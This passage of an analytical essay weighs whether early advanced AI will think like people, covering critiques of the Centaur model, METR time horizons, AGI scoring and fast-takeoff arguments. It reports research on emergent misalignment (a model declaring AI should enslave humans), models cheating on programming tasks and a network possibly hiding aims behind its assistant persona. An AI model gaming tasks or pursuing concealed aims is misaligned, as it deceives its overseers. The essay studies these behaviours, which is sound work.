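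Llama's score matters more for the human-likeness argument than Centaur's. Llama was trained on an enormous amount of human writing, yet it predicted people's choices slightly worse than the psychologists' simple models did. It became Centaur, a good model of human behaviour in experiments, only after further training on millions of recorded choices. Developers train commercial assistants to give correct and helpful answers instead, so Centaur's success does not show that those assistants behave like experimental subjects.

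Critics also question whether Centaur behaves like a person. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes predicting a person's next choice from producing a whole series of human-like choices. Suppose someone picks option A fifty times, notices that B now pays better, and picks B fifty times. A rule that always predicts a repeat of the last choice will be wrong only once after the first trial. But if the same rule makes the choices itself, it will never switch to B.

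When Namazova and colleagues had Centaur play such a game, it adapted only weakly after the payoffs reversed, and in some runs not at all. Llama without the extra training looked more like a normal learner, although it was the worse predictor. That test compared the models with a simple learning formula rather than with recorded human behaviour, which the other two tests used. On a card-sorting test outside its training data, Centaur made many more errors than people, both by sticking to old rules and by losing track of the current one.

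The third test, the "horizon task", produced a direct disagreement. In this task, people try unfamiliar options more often when they have more turns left to use what they learn. Binz and colleagues had also let Centaur play by itself, and reported that it earned about as many points as people (54.1 against 52.8) and explored to a similar degree. Namazova and colleagues found that the number of turns left did not affect Centaur's choices the way it affects people's. Similar total scores don't rule out this difference, because several patterns of exploration can earn the same number of points.

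In *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, Liu and Ding (2025) removed the instructions from four experiments or replaced them with an order to always answer "J". Centaur still predicted participants' choices better than the specialised models on all four tasks, though less well than with the real instructions. Liu and Ding conclude that Centaur relies on statistical cues instead of understanding the task. The test with the false order is weaker evidence for this than it appears. A good predictor should have ignored the order, since the transcript still contained the participant's earlier choices, which were not all "J". The test that deleted everything except the sequence of choices is stronger evidence. Centaur still beat the specialised models on two of the four tasks, so part of its advantage must come from regularities such as how often people repeat a choice.

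Other critics object that Centaur lacks human limits. Critics cited by Science (2025) pointed out that it can recall far more digits than a person and react at superhuman speed. *Centaur: A model without a theory* argues that nothing in the model imposes the most basic constraints of human cognition, so simple changes to an experiment produce wildly implausible behaviour. This may be the most relevant criticism for safety planning, because even a model built specifically to imitate people did not pick up the memory limits that slow them down.

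A good fit also doesn't show how people reach their choices. Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026), in *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, use the term "ascription fallacy" for inferring human-like mechanisms from human-level performance. They gave other language models a description of one of Centaur's main tasks, without training them on it, and in some cases found no statistically significant difference between their fit and Centaur's. These estimates are crude, because they had to estimate each model's probabilities from repeated answers at a setting where its answers hardly vary. Another method, GeCCo, has a language model write short, readable programs that simulate the participants. According to *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (2026), those programs matched or exceeded Centaur. A short program and a network with 70 billion parameters cannot both work the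 way a participant's mind does unless the network has learned something equivalent to the program.

*Not Even Wrong* (2025) concludes that Centaur models behaviour but not cognition, and adds that the same method could fit data from any source, including non-human ones. Centaur may still be useful to psychologists. In *Sparks of In Silico Cognitive Science* (2026), AI agents designed fifty experiments, ran them on participants simulated by Centaur, and built theories from the results. The researchers then tested the theories in ten experiments with real people and report that theories built this way can carry over to people.

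### Similar representations

Researchers look inside a model by recording the numbers its layers compute as it processes text. Bertolazzi and colleagues averaged these numbers over the arguments a model classified as valid, did the same for those it classified as invalid, and subtracted the second average from the first. The result is a direction, v = μ(valid) − μ(invalid), that points from "invalid" towards "valid". They found a direction from "false" to "true" in the same way.

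The "valid" and "true" directions were similar. Their cosine similarity, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated, ranged from 0.53 to 0.64 in the two main models. The direction for a control concept, whether one category includes another, had a similarity of only 0.10 to 0.13 with the "valid" direction. Adding the "true" direction to a model's activity led the model to call invalid arguments valid. The belief effect was larger in models whose two directions were more alike, and separating the directions reduced it.

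These experiments identify a cause of the bias in models, which the behavioural studies could not do, but the cause in people may be different. The leading explanation of the human bias is that a fast, intuitive system competes with a slower, deliberate one, and brain-imaging studies have linked the two systems to different regions. In the models, the cause is overlapping directions within one network, although nobody has looked for such directions in people in the same way.

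Direct comparisons with the brain are harder to interpret. *Centaur* (2024), an earlier version of the Centaur paper, used brain scans of 94 people who each made 300 choices in a learning game. It tested how well the numbers inside a model could predict activity in each brain region, and Centaur's numbers did better than Llama's in every layer. But Da Pelo and colleagues report that models without Centaur's training can reach similarly high agreement. Any model that keeps track of the game, for example by recording which option was rewarded last time, will contain information that helps predict a player's brain activity.

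Models also resemble one another. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung, Wang and Isola (2024) proposed that neural networks are converging on a shared representation of the world as they improve. They gave about a thousand pictures to vision models and the matching captions to language models. For each item, they found its ten nearest neighbours within each model and counted how many the two kinds of model had in common. Better language models agreed more with the vision models, even though the language models had been trained only on text and the vision models mainly on images. The best-matched pair shared about 16% of neighbours, or one or two out of ten. That is well above the 1% or so expected by chance, but most of the neighbours still differed.

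Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that common measures of similarity between networks rise with network size even when there is no real likeness. After they corrected for this, most of the apparent agreement about overall structure disappeared, but agreement about which items are neighbours remained. The remaining agreement gives some support to the human-likeness argument. If very different networks group things alike because the world is grouped that way, human brains may do the same. But that likeness would come from the world rather than from the fact that humans wrote the text, and it would not limit the systems' ability.

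AlphaZero, which learned chess without human games, shows that a system can represent concepts that people do not. Schut and colleagues, in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), looked for these concepts as directions in its network that separated the lines of play it chose from those it rejected. They kept the ones that described AlphaZero's games better than human games, and that an earlier, weaker version of the network could learn from examples. Four leading grandmasters then tried to solve positions that illustrated the concepts, studied AlphaZero's moves in them, and tried new positions of the same kind. All four did better on the new positions.

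The experiment had four players and no comparison group that practised without AlphaZero's moves, so it cannot show how much of the gain came from the concepts. It does suggest that some of the concepts a superhuman system uses are new to people but still learnable. However, the method works best for ideas that a person can pick up from a few examples, and the researchers had already discarded the concepts that a weaker network failed to learn.

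### Different steps to the same answer

Researchers have traced some procedures step by step. Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) examined how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model since replaced by newer ones, adds 36 and 59. The model uses two paths at once. One estimates that the answer is near 92, and the other works out only the last digit, using the fact that numbers ending in 6 and 9 add up to a number ending in 5. The model combines the two results to get 95.

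When asked how it got the answer, the model described the method taught in schools: add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, then add the tens. This explanation matches the ones people write, but the model actually used the two-path method, which training produced without anyone teaching it because it worked. Someone who read only the explanation would wrongly conclude that the model adds the way people do.

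People also give inaccurate accounts of their own thinking. The psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued in 1977 that people who explain their behaviour often supply a plausible reason instead of observing the real one. So a wrong explanation alone does not show that the model thinks differently from a person. The two paths are better evidence of a difference, though an adult doing quick mental arithmetic may also estimate the total and check the last digit. Anthropic's researchers got a satisfying picture of the model's computation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, so such examples may not be typical.

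The procedure for syllogisms looks more familiar. *FregeLogic at SemEval 2026 Task 11* (2026) describes earlier research that found a three-stage circuit in language models. The circuit suppresses the term that the two premises share, and then attention heads, which move information between parts of the text, carry the remaining terms to the answer. Students of logic similarly learn that the shared term never appears in the conclusion. Other attention heads, which encode beliefs about the world, interfere with the circuit. A model can therefore contain a general method for logic and still give biased answers, so its mistakes do not prove that it only matches patterns.

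Some resemblances are in how thought is organised overall, not in the steps of a particular task. According to global workspace theory, which the psychologist Bernard Baars proposed in the 1980s, the brain has many specialised processes that work in parallel and a small shared workspace that makes selected information available to all of them. In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues described a workspace-like structure in a language model. The resemblance would mean most if the structure, like the human workspace, could hold only a little at a time, because later layers of a language model can use the output of earlier layers even without a workspace. Even then, two systems could share information in the same way but use it to carry out quite different procedures.

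### The persona selection model

If the procedures can be so unlike ours, one may wonder why assistants seem so human. In 2025 a Claude model that was running a small shop in Anthropic's office told customers that it would deliver their orders in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. Anthropic's *The persona selection model*, from February 2026, offers an explanation in three steps:

1. To predict text written by and about people, a network has to learn to simulate many characters, with their knowledge, moods and aims.
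2. Later training selects one of these characters, the helpful assistant, and refines it.
3. Users then deal with that character, so its behaviour follows human patterns.

The second step resembles how a reader forms an opinion of a character in a novel. Each training example makes some characters more probable and others less. Suppose a network starts by assigning 90% probability to an honest programmer, who leaves a hidden security hole in 5% of programs, and 10% to a malicious one, who does so in 50%. After one example with a hidden hole, the probability of the malicious character rises to 0.05/(0.05 + 0.045), or about 53%. After two, it is about 92%. These numbers are invented to illustrate how a narrow lesson about code could change a model's behaviour in general.

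*Emergent Misalignment* (Betley et al., 2025) trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote insecure code without telling the user. The model then gave disturbing answers to questions unrelated to code, about 20% of the time on a selected set of questions, and sometimes declared that AI should enslave humans. This did not happen when the users in the training examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class. The persona account explains the difference. An honest programmer would also write insecure code for such a class, so those examples are not evidence that the character is bad.

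Anthropic saw a similar pattern when its models learned to cheat on programming tasks. The models went on to misbehave in other ways, but much less if their training instructions had said that cheating was acceptable. OpenAI researchers also found a direction in internal activations that becomes more active in models with this kind of broad misbehaviour. In ordinary pretraining text, the same direction responds most strongly to quotations from morally dubious characters.

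A simpler explanation for some of these results might be that training on harmful code strengthens a general tendency towards harm, without the network representing any character. The experiment with the security class counts against the crudest version of this explanation, since the code there was just as insecure. Researchers could further distinguish the two explanations by checking whether harmless traits of the same character, such as its tone or tastes, spread along with the bad behaviour.

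The model explains why an assistant acts like a person, which makes the assistant's behaviour easier to predict and gives developers some influence over its values. It explains much less about the network that enacts the assistant. Anthropic describes a range of possibilities. At one end, the network resembles a neutral simulator, and any aims belong to the character. At the other, the network has aims of its own and uses the character as a mask. Claude's account of its addition is consistent with any point in this range, because a human-like character would describe the method taught in school whatever the network had actually done.

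Anthropic also leaves open whether the account will stay accurate as developers put more effort into later stages of training. Reinforcement learning can reward behaviour that no character in the pretraining text ever showed. Researchers could test for this by repeating the insecure-code experiment on versions of one model with different amounts of reinforcement learning. If the bad behaviour spread less in the versions with more reinforcement learning, or spread in ways that no human character would explain, the human persona would be losing influence over what the system does.

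## What limits early advanced systems

Practical limits can keep a system near human level for a while even if it doesn't think like a person. The strongest version of the human-likeness argument therefore includes few claims about how systems work internally. On this view, the first systems able to do most expert work will be expensive to run, make mistakes over long tasks, learn poorly on the job and depend on experiments that take months no matter how clever the experimenter is.

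The technology writer Ramez Naam defended much of this position in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* in November 2026, calling AI's abilities in real work "impressive but also dramatically inferior" to those that influential forecasts and benchmarks project. Some people who build the systems partly agree. Genewein and colleagues report a "relatively broad consensus" that current methods, which freeze a model's parameters once training ends, will not reach human-level AGI. They list better memory, learning during use, and sound decisions in interactive settings among the missing pieces, and note that very large research communities are working on these problems.

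Whether such limits give planners time depends on what kind of limits they are:

- **Limits that people share.** People also make more mistakes in longer projects, fall for believable but invalid arguments, and have to wait for the results of experiments.
- **Limits that people do not have.** A model with frozen parameters can finish a week's work and retain nothing from it.
- **Human limits that machines lack.** People get tired, work on one thing at a time, and take decades to train.

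### How long a task models can finish

The best-known evidence on long tasks comes from METR, a nonprofit organisation that evaluates AI systems. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the time horizon, the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that a model completes at a stated success rate. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure:

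1. METR pays professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful attempts. Where METR has no reliable times, it uses estimates.
2. An AI agent attempts each task six times.
3. METR fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the length of the task.
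4. The 50% horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50%, and the 80% horizon is the length at which it crosses 80%.

The curve has the form p(t) = 1/(1 + (t/h)^b), where t is the length of the task, h is the 50% horizon and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Setting p to 0.8 gives an 80% horizon of h × 4^(−1/b). *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), an online forum post, relays the figures METR first reported for OpenAI's GPT-5, a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes. These figures imply that b is about 0.8. If the same curve held for very short tasks, GPT-5 would succeed 99% of the time only on tasks of about half a minute or less. This is only an extrapolation, because METR does not publish 99% horizons, which would take many more very short tasks to measure. It shows how much less a user can delegate when failure has serious consequences.

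METR calculates a task's length by averaging the times of only the successful human attempts, so its time horizons don't measure how reliable people are, and many professionals may fail at a two-hour task. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so a time horizon also doesn't measure how long an agent can work alone.

Recent time-horizon estimates are unreliable because METR has too few long tasks. When METR (2026) revised its method in January, only 31 of its 228 tasks were estimated to take a person eight hours or more, and it had measured human times for only five of those. It put the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at 320 minutes, with an interval from under three hours to over twelve. Its estimate for GPT-5 rose from 138 to 214 minutes, mainly because the tasks had changed. In May, when it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, METR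 warned that its suite could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. If a model succeeds at nearly every task, there are too few failures to show where its success rate drops to half.

The two horizons can also differ widely for the same model. METR's February figures for Claude Opus 4.6 were 14 and a half hours at 50% and about an hour at 80%. The size of the gap is uncertain, because the 50% figure was close to the limit of what the task suite could measure and METR corrected an error in its calculations the following month. But a manager who needed the work to be right four times out of five would have had good reason to plan around the 80% figure.

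Equal multiples of the time horizon may not be equal steps in ability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's data on 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time humans take. He found that 30-minute tasks were hardly more difficult for AI than two-minute tasks, so going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours. Part of the rise from GPT-4's horizon of 3.5 minutes to Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 60 minutes came from this easy stretch. Claude Opus 4.5 came out nine months after Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a horizon more than five times as long, a rise that was outside the easy stretch and had a doubling time of less than four months.

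METR's tasks are also cleaner than most work, since each is self-contained and has a result that a program can check. A two-hour task represents what a new hire could do in two hours, not what someone who already knows the project could do. METR has found that agents do worse on messier tasks and that their scores drop substantially when graders judge the whole result instead of running an automatic check.

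Naam thinks this gap is the main fact about current AI. He uses data from OpenAI and Google about work inside those companies. He reports that the length of task OpenAI's systems could complete there with 80% success grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than in forecasts based on METR's chart. This is good evidence that benchmark horizons overstate what a company can delegate to AI today. It is weaker evidence about the trend, because four months is a short period and the mix of work employees give to AI can change in that time.

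### Slips and blind spots

Longer tasks give a model more chances to make a mistake, but that does not fully explain why it fails at them more often. If a model had the same small chance of a fatal mistake in every minute of a task, its success rate would fall exponentially with the task's length, and its 80% horizon would be log 0.8 / log 0.5, or about 32%, of its 50% horizon. For GPT-5 that would be 44 minutes, but METR measured 25. METR's results for individual tasks suggest that success also depends a good deal on which task the model gets. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

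*The Hot Mess of AI* (2026) makes a similar distinction with a standard formula from statistics, error = bias² + variance. Bias is a tendency towards the same wrong answer, and variance is inconsistency between attempts. If the right answer is 10, a model that always outputs 12 has a squared bias of 4 and no variance. A model that outputs 8 half the time and 12 the other half has no bias and a variance of 4. The two models have the same average squared error, but only the first is wrong in a predictable direction. The share of error due to variance is the model's "error-incoherence", which the researchers found grew as models spent longer reasoning or acting. Failures on long tasks therefore looked more like industrial accidents than like steady pursuit of the wrong goal.

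People are inconsistent too, but inconsistency is easier to reduce in machines. Averaging k independent attempts reduces the expected squared error to bias² + variance/k, so averaging four attempts cuts the variance to a quarter. If a program can check the answer, a developer can run many attempts and keep one that passes. Neither method helps with tasks where every attempt fails.

Go programs have a stubborn blind spot of this kind. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained a program solely to beat KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs. The attacker won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, although human amateurs could easily beat the attacker. Its main trick was to let KataGo form a ring of stones and then slowly surround the ring. KataGo did not respond to the threat until it was too late. Kellin Pelrine,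 a strong amateur and a member of the research team, learned the trick and won 14 of 15 games against a top program without a computer's help. The team later tried three defenses, and newly trained attackers got past all of them.

Human experts have blind spots too, and chess masters study their opponents to find them. But a human expert who lost to this trick would probably spot it within a few games, whereas KataGo would keep losing to it because it doesn't learn from the games it plays against users.

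### Scores on a human model of the mind

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks et al., 2025) tries to measure such gaps systematically. It defines AGI as AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. Its test is based on the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists built from a century of human test results and which divides mental ability into broad components. The test has ten components worth ten points each, and a score of 100% would mean AGI.

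| Ability (out of 10) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

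The total more than doubled in two years, but nearly all of the gain came from six of the ten abilities. Three did not change, and one of those was still at zero. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects that equal weights can hide such a zero. A system with full marks on the other nine abilities would score 90% but retain nothing new from one session to the next. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) notes that the total is an arithmetic mean, which lets a strength in one ability make up for a weakness in another. A geometric mean, the tenth root of the ten scores multiplied together, would give GPT-5 a total of zero.

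Which average is better depends on whether something else can substitute for the missing ability. Reynolds points out that many models get by with a very large context window (the text a model can take in at once) or by looking things up in an external store. Similarly, a person who could form no new memories might manage for a while with a good notebook. But a notebook would hardly turn a new hire into someone with ten years' experience, who no longer has to look most things up.

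### The program around the model

ARC-AGI-3 is a test made up of small interactive games that come without instructions, so the player has to explore to work out the rules and the goal. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, reports that people can solve every game. When it released the test in March 2026, the best score by a leading model was 0.50%, from Claude Opus 4.6. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.16% in July.

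On 3 September the foundation published two scores for GPT-6 Astra, 62.7% and 99.9%. The same model ran in two different harnesses, which are programs that pass information to a model and carry out its actions. The lower score came from the foundation's standard harness, which treats every company's model alike. The higher score came from a harness that uses OpenAI's features for managing context, the information available to the model during a long session.

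The foundation uses the lower score to compare models, which is fair because the higher one partly measures OpenAI's engineering. The higher score matters more for safety planning, which depends on what the whole system can do. It also suggests that much of Astra's remaining trouble with the games came from keeping track of a long session rather than from working out the rules. Better handling of context isn't lasting learning, though, because the model's parameters are the same after the session as before it.

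### Judgement

Research involves tasks that no program can check, such as deciding which question is worth asking and whether a result means anything. Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 research questions from two unpublished papers written for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agents did all the engineering themselves, but the researchers who had written the papers reviewed the results and rejected both. A run on one of the questions with another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had a similar outcome. The study covered only two questions, and researchers may judge other people's answers to their own questions harshly.

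METR's latest tests support the same conclusion. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) presented METR's results on longer, more open-ended tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. In one task, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. In another, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Sayash Kapoor, co-author of *AI as Normal Technology*, said he was not surprised that models fall short on open-ended work.

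Reinforcement learning probably explains much of this, because it needs a score for each attempt and a scientist may wait years to find out whether a new line of research was worth starting. The resulting systems have uneven abilities. The commentator Zvi, in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, says OpenAI's newest model has "very high intelligence" and "very low wisdom", because it solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what the user wanted. His newsletter *AI #196* reports that Anthropic has since used Claude to shorten the Riemann Hypothesis proof to 76,000 lines, and that AI remains remarkably bad at writing. These are one user's impressions, though Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, acknowledged that the company had more work to do on making the models nice to work with.

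Poor judgement does not make a system useless to researchers who can supply the judgement themselves. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as a year earlier, mostly because of AI, while human researchers remained in control, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

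### Cost, copies and speed

Cost is the most temporary limit in the argument. Genewein and colleagues conservatively estimate that better hardware and algorithms cut the computing cost of a fixed AI workload by a factor of four each year. At that rate, OpenAI's $15 million Navier–Stokes effort would cost less than $1 million after two years and about $15,000 after five. But Genewein and colleagues also note that more advanced systems may need much more computation and that competitors may feel obliged to use them, so the best system available could remain expensive even as older ones become cheap.

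Running a second copy of a model takes only another computer, while a company that wants another senior engineer has to find one or spend years training one. METR can in theory run about a thousand attempts at its tasks in a day, but technical problems and checks for cheating mean an evaluation takes a week or two. Copies also share the same faults, so a trick that works against KataGo would work against a thousand copies of it.

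### Whether the unevenness comes from the yardstick

GPT-5 scored only three out of ten for speed in the table above, yet METR found that agents usually finish software tasks several times faster than people. Both results can be right, because the framework's definition of speed comes from tests of human mental abilities, while METR measured how long agents took to finish software tasks. Much of what looks like an uneven profile may likewise come from using human abilities as the standard. If calculators were the standard, people would look uneven too, because they can raise children and write novels but can't multiply two ten-digit numbers without paper.

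Hector Zenil of King's College London argues in Nautilus' *Looking for Signs of Intelligence in Chatbots* (2026) that the ARC puzzles measure whether a system behaves like a human, which is not the same as being intelligent. His team built a test based on the mathematical theory of randomness. A system does well if it can find a short description of some data and use it to predict whatever is predictable. Newer versions of some models did worse on this test than their predecessors. Zenil concludes that developers have been tuning their models to do well on tests modelled on people.

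So a test that was not built around human abilities still showed uneven strengths and weaknesses, but in a different pattern. Zenil's standard is not neutral either, since he chose it to capture the kind of intelligence that is useful in science. The most general standard would be a system's average performance across every world a computer could simulate. Genewein and colleagues discuss a theoretical agent, AIXI, that is ideal by this standard, but no real computer can run it.

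The Go programs show that some unevenness is in the systems themselves and doesn't depend on a comparison with human abilities. KataGo is trained only to win at Go, yet it loses to an opponent that any decent club player could beat. GPT-5's failures are less clear evidence, because the tasks it always failed are comparable to those it always completed only in that people need about as long for them. METR expects time horizons across all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude, and some of that spread must reflect which tasks people happen to find quick.

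Comparing AI with humans is still the right way to judge when it could replace a worker, because employers designed jobs around what people can do. But a system's strongest abilities, which may have no human counterpart, matter more for judging how powerful it is.

### How long the named limits have lasted

AI systems have quickly overcome limits that a program can test. Scores for on-the-spot reasoning rose from zero to seven points between GPT-4 and GPT-5. AI systems took about six months to beat ARC-AGI-3, even by the lower of Astra's two scores. In January, one researcher made forecasts for 2026, then wrote a month later in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the software forecasts already felt "much too conservative".

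Models also appeared weak when working without a chain of thought. The median forecast, based on data up to April 2026, was that models answering without written reasoning could pass a time horizon of seven minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* put Astra at probably 15 to 40 minutes in September 2026, although Astra was near the test's ceiling and the full range ran from eight minutes to an hour.

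Reliability has improved more slowly than some people expected. GPT-5's 80% horizon was 25 minutes in August 2025, and one version of the AI 2027 forecast had that horizon reaching four hours by the end of the year. A reader of tdo's post compared the two that month and doubted that any model would reach eight times GPT-5's figure in 2025. The doubt was justified, since Claude Opus 4.6 had reached only about an hour by February 2026.

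The limits that have lasted longest are ones that people do not have. GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored zero for storing long-term memories, and Genewein and colleagues still list continual learning as a missing piece, even though their text cites the Navier–Stokes proof. Several attempts to fix the weakness of Go programs failed. Poor judgement is harder to classify because many people have it too, but few human experts combine it with the ability to prove theorems that no one else could.

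These inhuman limits do give planners time, as proponents of the second view argue, but they make it hard to know how much. If a system already beats the best mathematicians and programmers and lacks only lasting memory and good judgement, adding those would take it straight past human level.

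## Why a human-like mind could also advance quickly

Only some human limits come from the way people think. Each person also has one body, a brain of a fixed size and perhaps forty years of working life, and a program has none of these limits. A system with lasting memory, sound judgement and no odd gaps would be the best case for the human-likeness argument, because it would think as a capable person does. But it could still pass human level sooner than the third step of that argument implies.

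### The anthropomorphic dilemma

In 2023 Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who works on AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to try to do what people would want), argued that human-like thinking would not buy planners time. His argument is about the first AI system that can do almost any task, however long, at least as well as a person competent at it:

1. The system will either work internally much as humans do, or it will not.
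2. If it does, developers can make it far more capable without much difficulty, and the takeoff can be very fast.
3. If it does not, people cannot use their familiarity with their own minds to work out what it is thinking or trying to do.

If he is right, planners cannot have both usable time and reliable intuition, which is the combination that the human-likeness argument promises.

Benson-Tilsen counts a system as working the way humans do if it has most of the underlying sources of human ability, which he calls "dark matter" because nobody can yet explain most of them. Human quirks such as anger, aging, slow arithmetic and confirmation bias are neither necessary nor sufficient. Experiments on whether language models share human biases are therefore poor evidence on this question, because a system can pick up a bias without whatever lets people invent mathematics.

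He expects such a mind to gain a lot from size, because ideas are often useful in combination. A mind with n ideas has n(n − 1)/2 pairs to try, so going from 1,000 ideas to 2,000 raises the number of pairs about fourfold, from 499,500 to 1,999,000. The larger mind still has to find the few useful pairs, so the real gain may be smaller.

He also points out that feedback on some skills, such as choosing a line of research, takes so long to arrive that nobody can practise them often. Research on expertise supports him. *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* cites 1992 work by Shanteau in which weather forecasters and chess masters performed well while intelligence analysts and stock brokers did not, largely because of differences in feedback. Copies that pooled the results of a thousand research careers would have far more to learn from than any one scientist.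 Pooling would help less with long-range political forecasting, where experts have done no better than untrained newspaper readers, perhaps because there is almost no pattern to learn.

A mind that does not work like ours is hard to understand. Benson-Tilsen thinks people understand one another by finding a counterpart of the other person's idea in their own mind. Two people can predict what each will do with a coffee cup because the cup means much the same to both. An observer of an unfamiliar mind can rely only on its past behaviour, and patterns in that behaviour may not hold once the mind applies its abilities in new ways.

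Benson-Tilsen admits that all this might be wrong. Human-likeness varies by degree and along many dimensions, so the first system may be an ambiguous mix. A mind might also draw on different sources of ability and still be easy to understand, and the demands of law, negotiation or mathematical proof might constrain any mind's behaviour, however it works. Grandmasters learned new chess concepts from AlphaZero, which gives these doubts some support, though the grandmasters already knew the game.

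### What a mind gains in software

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguishes three forms of superintelligence. Speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, but much faster. Collective superintelligence consists of many minds that together far outperform any existing organisation. Quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and qualitatively much smarter, as humans are compared with chimpanzees. Only the third form requires a change in how the mind thinks.

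Genewein and colleagues list six advantages of digital over biological intelligence, most of which would help to produce speed or collective superintelligence.

| Advantage | How it works | Form it mainly helps |
|---|---|---|
| Input and output speed | Current models can take in several books in seconds | Speed |
| Processing speed | More computing power shortens each line of thought or runs more of them in parallel | Speed |
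| Memory | The system can keep far more in mind at once and memorise large parts of the internet | Quality |
| Independence from hardware | The system can move to a better computer, perhaps while running | Speed |
| Exact copying | A copy has everything the original has learned, and operators can pause or restore it | Collective |
| Shared experience | Copies can exchange records of what they did, or even the adjustments that training made | Collective |

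All six advantages grow as computers improve, while human brains stay as they are. One drawback is that analogue devices could in principle use less energy than digital ones. Genewein and colleagues also cite Neil Lawrence, who argues that people form deep, compact ideas because they can communicate only slowly, and that a machine able to transmit everything may never need to form them. Sharing experience also has a limit, since watching a record of someone else's decisions is not always enough to learn to make good ones.

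Developers could also change the mind itself. Steven Byrnes, a safety researcher at the Astera Institute, suggests in *Foom & Doom 1* (2025) that they could give it more neurons, or make it care more about ideas and less about status and gossip. Such changes are riskier than copying because they require some understanding of how the mind works. But a developer can try a change on one copy, test the result and restore a backup if the copy gets worse.

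### Human brains in software

Whole brain emulation would be the purest case of a human-like mind in a computer. Engineers would scan a brain finely enough to map its cells and connections, model how each kind of cell behaves, and run the model. Nobody has done this with a human brain. If it worked, the emulation would think like a human, quirks included, because it would reproduce the workings of a human brain.

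In 2008 the economist Robin Hanson debated Yudkowsky online about whether an AI could improve itself very quickly. The exchange later became a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). Hanson doubted that a small team could suddenly pull far ahead of everyone else, but he took emulation seriously as a cause of rapid change. According to *[SEQ RERUN] Emulations Go Foom*, his post of 22 November 2008 described what he considered the most likely way for a takeoff to happen. Carl Shulman also contributed posts on emulation to the debate.

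Emulating a brain requires no theory of intelligence, so engineers might succeed without learning how to improve a mind. A scanned brain would also be hard to edit because it is so complicated. Even then, a company could choose to copy someone highly skilled, and every copy would start with that person's skill. In a forecasting contest described in Sotala's review, for example, the best amateurs scored 0.25 in the first year and the other participants 0.37, where lower is better and random guessing scores 0.5. The best forecasters predicted events 300 days away more accurately than the others predicted events 100 days away.

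Suppose a company emulates one good researcher and runs 1,000 copies at ten times human speed. In one year, the copies would do 10,000 researcher-years of work. Their output would probably be less than 10,000 times that of one researcher, because researchers duplicate one another's work and compete for the same easy discoveries. Nobody knows how much this would reduce the output of copied minds. If output grew only with the square root of the number of copies, it would be 10 × √1,000, or about 316 times that of one researcher.

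On this assumption, making researchers faster raises output much more than adding researchers does. The company would need 100,000 researchers working at normal speed to get the same output, since √100,000 is also about 316. Waiting for experiments reduces the advantage, as Kelly's argument about thinkism implies. If a researcher spends half the year waiting for experiments that nobody can speed up, a mind that thinks ten times faster still needs 0.5 + 0.05 = 0.55 years to do the same work. It would finish only about 1.8 times faster, and the 1,000 copies would produce about 57 times as much as one researcher.

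The penalty could be larger than a square root because copies share blind spots and may all try the same thing. It could also be smaller if they cooperate better than people do. Shulman argues in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* that evolutionary pressures would favour groups of related emulations whose members are ready to sacrifice themselves for the group, which a human organisation can rarely ask of its staff.

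Tens of thousands of emulated experts running at ten times human speed could come close to superintelligence even by the strict definition of Genewein and colleagues, which requires a system to outdo a whole research field in a tenth of the time. Each emulated expert would still think exactly as a person does.

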